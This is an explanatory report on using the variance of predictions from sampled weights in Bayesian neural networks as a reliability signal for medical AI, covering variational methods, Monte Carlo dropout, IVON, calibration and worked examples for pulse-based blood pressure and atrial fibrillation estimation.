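# Predictive variance from sampled weights in Bayesian neural networks as a reliability signal in medical AI

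## What is a Bayesian neural network, and why would a clinician want its variance?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each one. An ordinary network gives one answer for a given chest X-ray or pulse recording, but a Bayesian network can give a different answer each time a computer draws a new set of weights from the distribution. The mean of these answers is the prediction. Their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) measures how much the answers differ, and researchers in medical AI have proposed using it to indicate how far a doctor should trust the prediction.

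Clinicians would want the variance partly because ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, point out that this leaves clinicians without a principled way to decide which outputs to believe. But the variance only helps if it is large when the network is wrong about a patient.

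### From one set of weights to a distribution

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer produces the output, such as a blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Once an engineer has chosen the layout of the layers, the weights determine the network's output for any input. Conventional training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs are close to the correct answers in the training data. It ends with a single list of weights, w.

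Many sets of weights may fit the same training data about equally well and still give different predictions for a new patient. Conventional training picks one set, while Bayesian inference uses all of them, each in proportion to its plausibility.

A Bayesian neural network begins with a prior, p(w), which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data are seen. A common choice gives every weight a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, so that very large weights are improbable. Choosing a prior is awkward because medical knowledge, such as what a cardiologist knows about blood pressure, doesn't indicate what any particular weight should be. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a Toronto doctoral thesis, conceded that a prior over weights "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". Later experiments make this problem look less serious.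 Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that predictive performance changed little with the width of the prior, and not much with its shape.

The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the outcomes in the training data D. For blood pressure, the usual assumption is that each measured value equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Weights whose outputs land far from the measured pressures then have a low likelihood. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after training:

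p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

For a new patient with input x, the predictive distribution of the outcome y is an average over the posterior:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

A Bayesian neural network makes a prediction for a patient by averaging the predictions from every possible setting of its weights, each counted in proportion to the posterior probability of that setting. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes the result as equivalent to an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

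In a made-up example, a network has only three possible weight settings, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. For one patient the settings predict 136, 138 and 143 mmHg, and for another they predict 126, 138 and 168. The weighted mean is 138 for both patients, but the predictions for the second patient vary much more. A conventional network that used only the most probable setting would report 136 and 126, without showing that the second figure is much less certain.

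### An integral nobody can compute, and thirty years of ways around it

For a deep network, this integral has no exact solution because the weights sit inside many layers of nonlinear functions, and p(D) is itself an integral over the same space. Trying every combination of weight values on a grid is impractical even for small networks. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1993), Neal trained a network of 16 hidden units to compute the position of a robot arm. It has 82 weights, including the constant terms, so trying just ten values for each would mean 10⁸² combinations. Image networks today have millions of weights.

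An average, however, is something one can estimate from a sample. If w₁, …, w_S are S sets of weights drawn from the posterior, then

p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y|x,w_s)

Each term is one pass, meaning one run of the patient's data through the network with one drawn set of weights. In practice, the draws nearly always come from an approximate posterior, a tractable distribution fitted to the training data. Historically, most work in the field has gone into developing such approximations.

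MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put "error bars" on a network's weights and output by using a Gaussian to approximate the true posterior. A year later, Hinton and van Camp developed a similar method from the theory of data compression in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. A weight takes fewer bits to transmit when it is specified less precisely, so they gave each weight a mean and a variance and trained both. They wanted to stop networks from fitting noise in small data sets, not to measure uncertainty about individual predictions.

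Neal sampled from the posterior itself using hybrid Monte Carlo, a simulation that moves through the space of weights and visits each region about as often as its posterior probability warrants. For the robot arm, a run took roughly four hours on a computer of the day. The averaged prediction had a slightly lower test error than the best conventional training, and the sampled networks disagreed more for inputs outside the region that the training data covered. The medical proposal builds on this second finding, which came from a problem with two inputs and 200 training cases.

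According to *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), more than a decade then passed without further work until Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, extended Hinton and van Camp's approach to most kinds of network. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues built on Graves's work with Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight. The method uses almost the same procedure as ordinary training and typically only doubles the number of values to learn. On a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits, it did about as well as dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting that switches off random units during training.

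Sampling from something close to the true posterior still took a great deal of computation. In 2021 Izmailov and colleagues used 512 of Google's specialised chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They wanted a reference for evaluating less demanding methods and did not recommend the procedure for practical use. Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the ordinary training before it, though mostly for networks with millions of weights rather than billions.

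### Two medical tasks and two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the testing of predictive variance in medicine uses photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical measurement of the pulse. A device shines light onto the skin and records how much comes back or passes through. That amount changes as each heartbeat changes the volume of blood in the tissue. Smartwatches and fingertip pulse oximeters work this way.

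One task is to estimate blood pressure from the shape of the PPG signal. Blood pressure in the clinic can differ from blood pressure at home, so doctors often recommend home monitoring. The usual cuff is cumbersome and cannot measure continuously. A watch could measure continuously if its estimates were good enough.

The other is to detect atrial fibrillation, a rapid and uncoordinated heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Episodes come and go, often without symptoms, so a short clinic visit easily misses them. Watching the pulse all day can catch them, and anticoagulant drugs can then reduce the risk of stroke.

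In either task, a prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations. If a watch slips during a run, it records a smeared pulse wave, and training on more smeared recordings would not restore the lost detail. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and enough data could remove it. A network trained on very few patients with a rare lung finding has little basis for recognising it, even on a sharp chest X-ray, and training on more X-rays of such patients would help.

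A network for atrial fibrillation already outputs a probability, but a second measure of uncertainty is useful because that probability comes from only one set of weights. Suppose every pass with newly sampled weights gives a probability of about 60%. The rhythm is then ambiguous under all the sampled weights. If half the passes give 25% and half give 95%, the mean is still 60%, but the prediction depends heavily on which weights were sampled. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about chest X-rays, where the output probabilities alone don't show whether a case is unlike those the model was trained on.

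A distribution over weights does not, however, cover everything a statistician would count as epistemic uncertainty. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) includes uncertainty about whether a model applies, because hospitals define and measure outcomes differently, their patients differ, and clinical practice changes over time. The researcher's habits, such as discarding incomplete records, also contribute. The posterior p(w|D) takes the training data and network design as given, so it does not account for a second hospital that defines outcomes differently.

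### A pressure of 138 against a limit of 140

Suppose a patient's watch estimates a systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers) of 138 mmHg, and the doctor's limit for treatment is 140, where hypertension begins under the 2024 European guidelines. If the true value is as likely to be above the estimate as below it, the doctor can conclude from the estimate alone only that the chance of exceeding the limit is less than one half.

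We can calculate that chance using the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the whole predictive distribution, which must include measurement noise. The figures below assume that this distribution is Gaussian.

| True systolic pressure, given an estimate of 138 mmHg | Standard deviation 3 mmHg | Standard deviation 15 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| Range that holds 95% of the probability | 132 to 144 | 109 to 167 |
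| Chance of exceeding 140 | 25% | 45% |
| Chance of exceeding 160 | practically none | 7% |
| Chance of being below 120 | practically none | 12% |

With a standard deviation of 3, the doctor can take the estimate to mean a pressure near the limit, probably just under it. With 15, the same 138 could mean an unremarkable pressure or one that clearly needs treatment. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) discuss a case of this type in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, a European guide to PPG devices. They suggest taking more measurements or using a more accurate instrument, which here would be a cuff.

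Which remedy works depends on the source of the 15. If it is noise that varies independently between recordings, averaging four recordings halves it to 7.5. If it reflects a kind of patient who is rare in the training data, the network may well make the same mistake on all four. *Before the Clinic* (2025) makes roughly this distinction, with further evaluation for ambiguous cases and abstention for cases beyond the model's competence, so that a person decides. A variance could therefore lead to accepting the prediction, measuring again, or referring the case to a person, and setting the thresholds is as much a medical question as a statistical one.

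All of this assumes that the stated uncertainty is right on average, which is called calibration. Among many patients with a stated 25% chance of exceeding 140, about a quarter should exceed it. Where the stated standard deviation is 3, the errors should typically be about 3. *Uncertainty quantification with approximate variational learning for wearable photoplethysmography prediction tasks* (Bench, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration as how well the predicted uncertainties reflect the underlying doubt in a prediction.

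A badly calibrated variance can be worse than none, since the doctor will act on it. If the network reports a standard deviation of 3 for a group of patients, but its errors for them have a standard deviation of 15, the range from 132 to 144 will contain the true pressure about 30% of the time instead of 95%. Bayesian methods don't prevent this when they approximate the posterior, and even the true posterior is only as good as its assumptions about noise and network design. Xu and colleagues, who favour Bayesian networks for medical images, acknowledge that without extra constraints in training, there is no guarantee that the uncertainty will be low for correct predictions and high for wrong ones.

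## Where do the sampled weights come from, and how good is the approximation?

Designers usually approximate the posterior by variational inference, which means choosing a simple family of distributions and searching it for the member closest to the true posterior. The choice of family affects how much the network's outputs differ between passes, so two methods trained on the same pulse recordings can give different variances for the same patient.

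### Bayes by Backprop: a mean and a spread for every weight

In Bayes by Backprop, Blundell and colleagues give each weight its own Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They treat the weights as independent (the mean-field assumption), so the approximate posterior q(w) is the product of these Gaussians.

The closest q is usually defined as the one that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[q ‖ p], which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical, and large when q often produces weights that are very improbable under p. It penalizes q much less for leaving out weights that are plausible under p, so the fitted distribution tends to be too narrow.

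The divergence from the true posterior looks impossible to compute, because the posterior contains the intractable p(D). Bayes' rule offers a way around this:

KL[q(w) ‖ p(w|D)] = KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D|w)] + log p(D)

E_q stands for the average over weights drawn from q. The last term is the same for every q, so training can ignore it. Minimising the other two terms is the same as maximising

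ELBO = E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)]

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) gets its name because it never exceeds log p(D), where p(D) is called the evidence. Its first term is high when weights drawn from q fit the training data well, and its second term penalizes q for moving away from the prior.

Without the penalty, training would shrink nearly every σ towards zero and produce an ordinary network, because random changes to well-fitted weights usually make the fit worse. With a Gaussian prior, the penalty includes −log σ for every weight, which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Each weight therefore keeps some spread, and keeps more if varying it does less harm to the fit.

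There is one more obstacle. Ordinary training works out how a small change in each adjustable number would change the objective, and a random draw from a Gaussian offers no obvious way to do this for μ and σ. Blundell and colleagues therefore draw a number ε from a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculate the weight from it:

w = μ + log(1 + e^ρ) · ε

The factor log(1 + e^ρ) is σ, written so that it stays positive for any ρ. If μ is 0.5, ρ is −3 and the draw gives ε = 1.2, then σ is about 0.049 and w is about 0.558. Once ε is known, w is an ordinary function of μ and ρ. A small increase in μ raises w by the same amount, and a small increase in ρ changes w by ε/(1 + e^−ρ) times as much, which is about 0.057 times here. The computer finds the gradient for w in the usual way, multiplies it by these factors to carry it over to μ and ρ, and adds the terms that come directly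 from the penalty. It repeats this with new draws for each small batch of training cases. At prediction time, every pass uses a new set of ε.

The method doubles the number of values to learn and slows training. In the digit-recognition experiments, each step took about twice as long as with dropout. The choice of prior also affected test error. With 1,200 units per layer, the error was 2.04% with a Gaussian prior and 1.32% with a prior that mixed a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, compared with 1.88% for ordinary training. The prior mattered little when Izmailov and colleagues sampled thoroughly, so some of its effect here may come from the approximation.

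### Giving a distribution to 1% of the weights

Some weights may not need a distribution. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of a trained network by |μ|/σ, the size of the mean relative to the spread, and set the lowest-ranked to zero. Removing 75% of the weights left the digit classification error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%. But these tests measured accuracy, and a weight that hardly affects accuracy could still contribute to the predictive variance.

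A partial Bayesian network gives distributions to some weights and fixed values to the rest. Some designers give distributions to a whole layer, often the last. Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury, in *Sparse Bayesian Networks*, choose individual weights across the network. They first train an ordinary network on medical images, then compute the gradient of the loss for each weight and select the weights with the largest gradients, to which the loss is most sensitive. Finally, they train again by variational inference, starting from the learned weights and giving Gaussians only to the selected weights.

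With 1% of the weights selected, the network has about half as many parameters as a fully Bayesian one and a fifth as many as an ensemble of five. When the task was outlining lung nodules on CT scans, training the partial network took less than 20% of the computation needed to train the fully Bayesian one. The partial network also had a higher Dice score (the overlap between predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect), at 0.80 compared with 0.67 for the fully Bayesian network.

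That gap probably reflects differences in training more than differences in the posteriors. Abboud and colleagues compared the networks under a fixed computing budget, and the fully Bayesian one converged slowly. Their results show that a designer can get a usable network with some weight uncertainty using much less computation. They don't show that 1% of the weights carry most of the epistemic uncertainty, because the study compared neither network with a thoroughly sampled posterior.

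### Monte Carlo dropout: switching units off

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found a way to sample weights from already trained networks. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps dropout on at prediction time instead of only during training, as is usual. For each pass, the computer draws a new mask that determines which units are off. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so each mask gives one sample of the weights.

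Dropout samples weights from a cruder distribution than a Gaussian for each weight. Each weight is either its trained value or zero, and all the weights leading out of a dropped unit become zero together. Gal and Ghahramani nevertheless showed that standard dropout training, combined with the usual penalty on large weights, approximately maximises an evidence lower bound. The posterior in their derivation is that of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that defines a probability distribution over functions.

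The method is appealing largely because it needs no additional parameters, requires no change to training, and can run its passes in parallel. Methods like Bayes by Backprop double the number of parameters and converge more slowly, which Gal and Ghahramani considered prohibitive.

The dropout rate p, the probability of switching a unit off, affects the spread of the draws. Suppose a unit with value a feeds into the next layer through a weight m. Most software divides the surviving values by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. The contribution am then varies between passes with a standard deviation of |am|√(p/(1 − p)). This is a third of |am| at a rate of 0.1 and equal to |am| at 0.5, and the formula does not include the number of training patients.

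The predictive variance also depends on design choices such as the activation function. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions beyond the data. They plotted a band of two standard deviations for a network with ReLU units, whose outputs can grow without limit. For a network with tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, they plotted eight standard deviations so that the band would be visible.

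### IVON: spread from the curvature of the loss

The Improved Variational Online Newton method (IVON) returns to an independent Gaussian for each weight, but trains the spreads differently. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed it to replace Adam, a standard training algorithm, at nearly the same cost. It sets each standard deviation to

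σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where λ is usually the number of training cases, h is the curvature of the average loss in the direction of that weight, and δ represents the prior. High curvature means that a small change in the weight quickly spoils the fit.

We can derive the formula from the evidence lower bound. Near its minimum, the total loss over N cases rises by about ½Nh(w − m)² when a weight w moves away from its mean m, so sampling w with variance σ² adds about ½Nhσ² on average. The prior adds ½Nδσ², and the divergence contributes −log σ. The sum of these three terms is smallest when σ² = 1/(N(h + δ)). With four times as many training cases and the same curvature, the standard deviation halves.

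Calculating the curvature exactly would take a lot of computation, so IVON estimates it from the sampled weights. At each step it draws a set of weights and computes the gradient for each one. It then multiplies each weight's gradient by its drawn value minus its mean, divided by σ². If the gradient tends to be higher when the drawn value is above the mean, the loss curves upwards. A running average of these estimates gives h.

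That average needs a starting value, the initial Hessian (the Hessian is the matrix of curvatures). Shen and colleagues report good results when each update keeps 99.999% of the old average. At that rate, the starting value still has a weight of about 37% in the average after 100,000 updates, leaving aside a small correction. A lower initial Hessian therefore spreads the sampled weights more widely for much of the training.

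In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network's accuracy depended heavily on this setting. Accuracy was 92.7% with an initial Hessian of 0.5, 86.7% with 0.01, and 9.9% with 0.001, which is no better than chance. The network with 9.9% accuracy also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) in the test, because it gave each class a probability of about 10% and was right about 10% of the time. Tuning the spread for calibration alone could therefore produce a useless model.

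IVON took as long as Adam to train a small image network and about 20% longer to train two sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the values inside a network that is common in image analysis. Bench and colleagues applied IVON and Monte Carlo dropout to PPG signals and found that IVON's initial Hessian and the dropout rate considerably affected the uncertainties.

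Three other approaches often appear as comparisons. A Laplace approximation trains a network in the ordinary way, then fits a Gaussian around the trained weights using the curvature of the loss there, much as MacKay did in 1992. The full version has to store how every weight varies with every other, which is unmanageable for large networks. Markov chain sampling, which includes Neal's hybrid Monte Carlo, can in principle reproduce the posterior, given enough time. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately from different starting weights and uses their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty.

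### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a network learns from more patients, but dropout at a fixed rate doesn't ensure this. Ian Osband raised the objection in 2016, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that duplicating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This is because training minimises an average loss, which is the same over two identical copies of the data as over one. A Bayesian calculation that treated the copies as new observations would give a narrower posterior.

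Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived". New patients are not copies of old ones, and training on them changes the weights, which may also change the spread. But the defect it identifies is real, because the dropout rate does not depend on the amount of evidence.

Gal accepted much of this. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) point out that at a fixed dropout rate a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and weights near zero cannot fit the data. One remedy is to train networks at many rates and choose the best on held-out data, but this takes a lot of computation, especially if each layer has its own rate.

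Concrete Dropout learns the dropout rates during training. It replaces the on/off switch with a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 0 or 1, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate, much as it adjusts ρ in Bayes by Backprop. A term in the objective pushes each rate towards 0.5, but its influence falls as the number of training cases grows.

To test this, Gal and colleagues generated points from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, and trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units. As the data increased from 10 points to 10,000, the between-pass spread fell and the estimated noise approached the true value of 1. The learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. In theory they should reach zero with unlimited data, so they were still far from the limit at 10,000 points. Osband and colleagues similarly caution that Concrete Dropout eventually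 improves the approximation, but with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close the result is to exact inference.

A later variant, *Rate-In* (2024), adjusts the dropout rates at prediction time according to how much information the dropout removes. On artificial data, it produced narrower and steadier intervals than a constant rate of 0.1. Making the rate depend on the input and the network is useful, but it doesn't account for the amount of training data. Bayes by Backprop and IVON avoid this objection because the objective they optimise includes the number of training cases.

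### Overconfidence between groups of patients

Independent Gaussians cannot represent how weights depend on one another in the real posterior. Raising one weight may do little harm to the fit if another falls to compensate, so the data may determine the sum of the two weights well but their difference poorly.

In a constructed example with two weights, the true posterior gives their sum a standard deviation of 1.0 and their difference one of 4.5. The closest pair of independent Gaussians gives both a standard deviation of 1.4. Predictions from different weight samples therefore vary slightly too much for a patient whose prediction depends on the sum, and less than a third as much as they should for one whose prediction depends on the difference. Patients who resemble the training data will tend to be of the first kind, because the data constrain the combinations of weights that matter for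 them. The variance is therefore most likely to be too small for unusual patients, for whom it would be most useful.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) examined a related case in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. If a training set contains many young adults and many people over 70 but nobody in between, the variance should be low for both groups and high for the ages between them. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Foong and colleagues proved that dropout cannot produce this pattern, and that independent Gaussians cannot produce it for certain arrangements of the data. No amount of training would help, because the approximating family does not contain the distributions needed.

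The same work proved that both families do contain suitable distributions when the network has two or more hidden layers, but standard variational training often failed to find them in the experiments. Shen and colleagues later showed that IVON, which also uses independent Gaussians, gave a wider band in the gap between two clusters of artificial data. This one example shows only that better training can sometimes find such a distribution.

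Fewer sources defend dropout as an approximation to the posterior. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which its uncertainty was nearly uniform across inputs and did not rise in gaps in the data or beyond its edge, whereas Gaussian variational inference did become less certain beyond the edge. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) concludes that dropout masks make the predictions more diverse but do not explore the weights well enough to represent the posterior.

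### One good region among many

Training from different random starting points leads to different sets of weights that fit about equally well. A single Gaussian per weight covers only the region around one of these sets. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks sampled around one solution made similar predictions, while networks trained from separate starts disagreed much more. This suggests that sampled weights understate epistemic uncertainty because they all come from one region.

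A missing region matters only if it produces different predictions for patients. Exchanging two units in a layer, along with all their connections, gives a different list of weights but exactly the same predictions, so leaving out such copies does no harm.

A simple way to cover those regions is to repeat the variational training from several starts and draw weights from all the results, though this takes much more compute. Shen and colleagues combined five IVON networks this way, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 94.4%, slightly above the 93.6% of a deep ensemble of five ordinary networks. The comparison is fair because both methods need five training runs. It also suggests that using several starts and sampling weights around each solution both help.

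### Cold posteriors

The objections so far concern how far the approximation is from the true posterior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) questioned whether the true posterior itself predicts well. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures make it sharper, as if each training case had been counted several times. In their experiments, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, while a "cold" posterior with T well below 1 predicted better.

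For a Gaussian posterior, a temperature of 0.1 reduces the variance of every weight to a tenth. When the spread of the weights is small, the between-pass variance also falls to roughly a tenth for every patient, so their ranking by certainty would hardly change. But if designers choose the temperature for its effect on accuracy, the size of the variance no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

Izmailov and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2021, using much more thorough Markov chain sampling. They found little benefit from cold posteriors and traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or cropped ones. Augmented copies are not independent observations, so it is unclear how many cases the likelihood should count. The problem therefore looks more like a badly specified likelihood than a failure of Bayesian inference,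 but it remains in medical imaging, where augmentation is common.

Many designers adjust the temperature without calling it that. In IVON, setting λ above the number of training cases cools the posterior. Abboud and colleagues multiply the divergence term by 0.01 when they classify chest X-rays. This can make the posterior colder or warmer than Bayes' rule prescribes, depending on whether the data term is a sum or an average over the training cases.

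### Does a closer approximation give better calibration?

Shen and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 using a network with only 272,000 weights. The table shows each method's accuracy, ECE and negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Lower is better for the last two.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
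|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (stochastic gradient descent) | 91.9% | 0.040 | 0.288 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.053 | 0.289 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer only | 91.5% | 0.033 | 0.284 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.008 | 0.242 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.008 | 0.219 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 93.6% | 0.014 | 0.198 |
| Five IVON networks combined | 94.4% | 0.029 | 0.179 |

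Methods with a stronger theoretical basis are not always better calibrated. Dropout uses the crudest distribution but ties with IVON for the lowest ECE. Bayes by Backprop uses the same family of distributions as IVON but is less well calibrated than ordinary training, so the training procedure must account for much of the difference between the two methods. Combining five IVON networks gives the best log-likelihood but raises the ECE, probably because averaging networks that are already well calibrated makes the combined confidence too low.

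Two comparisons also give some direct evidence of how close these methods come to the true posterior. A competition at NeurIPS 2021 scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a posterior sampled on hundreds of Google's specialised chips. An earlier version of the five-network IVON method won. Izmailov and colleagues had earlier found that deep ensembles, which do not try to approximate a posterior, came closer to full sampling than standard variational inference did. In both cases, covering several regions of the posterior seems to have helped more than describing one region carefully.

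More recent work mostly compares approximations with one another, which leaves open whether a closer match to the posterior is what improves calibration. In *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025) add Gaussian noise to the weights during both training and prediction, at a fixed or learned level. In a test using a network with one layer of 100 units and 200 artificial data points, their method's intervals were narrower than those of Monte Carlo dropout and contained more of the true values. The learned version sometimes needs an extra term to keep the noise from shrinking towards zero, which the divergence from the prior prevents in Bayes by Backprop.

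Xu and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of variational networks on unfamiliar inputs to the approximation rather than to Bayesian inference. But Izmailov and colleagues also saw poor predictions under distribution shift with full sampling, so a better approximation alone may not fix the problem.

Small networks for biosignals would be a good place to test whether the closest approximation also has the best calibration, because Sommer and Rügamer estimate that full sampling is feasible at that size. Researchers could compare dropout, IVON and full sampling on the same patients. The existing literature is less helpful than it appears, because some papers on "Bayesian neural networks" don't estimate uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) excluded 14 of 90 candidate papers from its review because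 they used the term for a way to prevent overfitting.

Bench and colleagues recommend a more practical approach to Monte Carlo dropout, training models at several dropout rates and keeping the one with the best calibration on a validation set. The size of the variance then depends on how well it matched the errors for those validation patients, and much less on how closely the dropout masks resemble draws from a posterior.

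## How do repeated passes become a mean and a variance?

Simple arithmetic turns the outputs of many passes into a prediction and a variance. For blood pressure, the network usually outputs a predicted pressure μ and a noise variance σ², which estimates how widely measured pressures scatter around μ for recordings like the input.

No data set lists the correct noise variance for each recording, so the network has to learn it indirectly. Kendall and Gal derive a loss from the Gaussian likelihood that trains both outputs. For a measured pressure y, it is

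loss = (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Raising σ² makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so over many similar recordings the network learns to set σ² to their average squared error. Smeared recordings produce large errors, so they get a large σ². They also have less influence on the predicted pressures, because the loss divides their squared errors by σ².

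### Five passes for one patient

Bench and colleagues use this procedure for PPG signals:

1. Draw a set of weights (for Monte Carlo dropout, a mask).
2. Run the recording through the network and store the predicted pressure and the noise variance.
3. Repeat until there are K passes.
4. Average the K pressures to get the prediction.
5. Calculate the variance of the K pressures, which is the between-pass variance.
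6. Average the K noise variances.
7. Add the between-pass variance to the average noise variance to get the predictive variance.

The addition follows from the law of total variance, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply to Bayesian networks:

Var(y) = Var_w(E[y|w]) + E_w[Var(y|w)]

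The subscript w marks a variance or average over draws of the weights. The first term comes from not knowing the weights. The second is the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew them.

Here is a made-up example with five passes, in mmHg and mmHg²:

| Pass | Predicted pressure | Squared distance from the mean | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 4 | 90 |
| 2 | 131 | 1 | 110 |
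| 3 | 126 | 16 | 100 |
| 4 | 134 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 131 | 1 | 80 |
| Average | 130 | 7.6 | 100 |

The predictive variance is 7.6 + 100 = 107.6, so the standard deviation is 10.4 mmHg. If the predictive distribution is roughly Gaussian, the true reading has a 95% chance of lying between about 110 and 150. Only 7% of the variance comes from differences between the passes.

This procedure divides by K, which underestimates the between-pass variance because the five pressures lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of all possible passes. Dividing by K − 1 corrects this and gives 9.5 instead of 7.6. With 50 passes, the correction is 2%.

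### The same calculation for a yes/no diagnosis

A network that detects atrial fibrillation outputs a probability p. It doesn't need a separate noise output, because a diagnosis coded as 1 or 0 has variance p(1 − p). Suppose three passes give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This total is the sum of the average of p(1 − p) over the passes, which is (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.21)/3 = 0.183, and the variance of the three probabilities, which is 0.027.

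For classification, researchers often use entropy instead of variance:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the diagnosis is certain. The entropy of the mean probability represents total uncertainty, the mean entropy of the passes represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between them represents epistemic uncertainty. For the three passes, these are 0.881, 0.783 and 0.098 bits.

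This difference is the mutual information between the diagnosis and the weights. Depeweg and colleagues show that it equals the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over the weights from learning this patient's true diagnosis. A case with high mutual information is therefore a good one for an expert to label and add to the training data.

The table compares these passes with the two cases from the beginning of the report, in which the mean probability was 60%.

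| Probabilities across passes | Total variance | Average of p(1 − p) | Between-pass variance | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.183 | 0.027 | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.098 |
| All 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Half 0.25, half 0.95 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 0.122 | 0.971 | 0.549 | 0.422 |

Both cases with a mean of 60% have the same total, because the total depends only on the mean probability. A doctor who already sees "60%" therefore learns nothing more from the total, only from how it divides into two parts. *JUCAL* (2026) compares strongly conflicting outputs to contradictory diagnoses from several doctors, and advises against taking a low aleatoric part literally in such a case. When networks are each confident but contradict one another, they give little reason to think that the patient's rhythm is clear.

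### Should the between-pass variance equal the squared error?

Even when the posterior is exact, its variance should not match the expected squared error of a prediction, because that error includes the noise in the new observation. Suppose we estimate a patient's average pressure from N independent readings with a noise variance of 100, and start with no prior preference for any value. The posterior variance of the average is 100/N, but the expected squared error when predicting the next reading is 100 + 100/N. With 10 readings the two figures are 10 and 110, and with 1,000 readings they are 0.1 and 100.1. As N grows, the posterior variance shrinks towards zero, as it should, but the expected squared error never falls below 100.

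Kendall and Gal found a similar pattern when they trained networks to estimate distances in photographs, using Monte Carlo dropout. The between-pass variance fell from 7.73 with a quarter of the training images to 4.38 with half and 2.78 with all of them, while the noise variance stayed close to 0.5.

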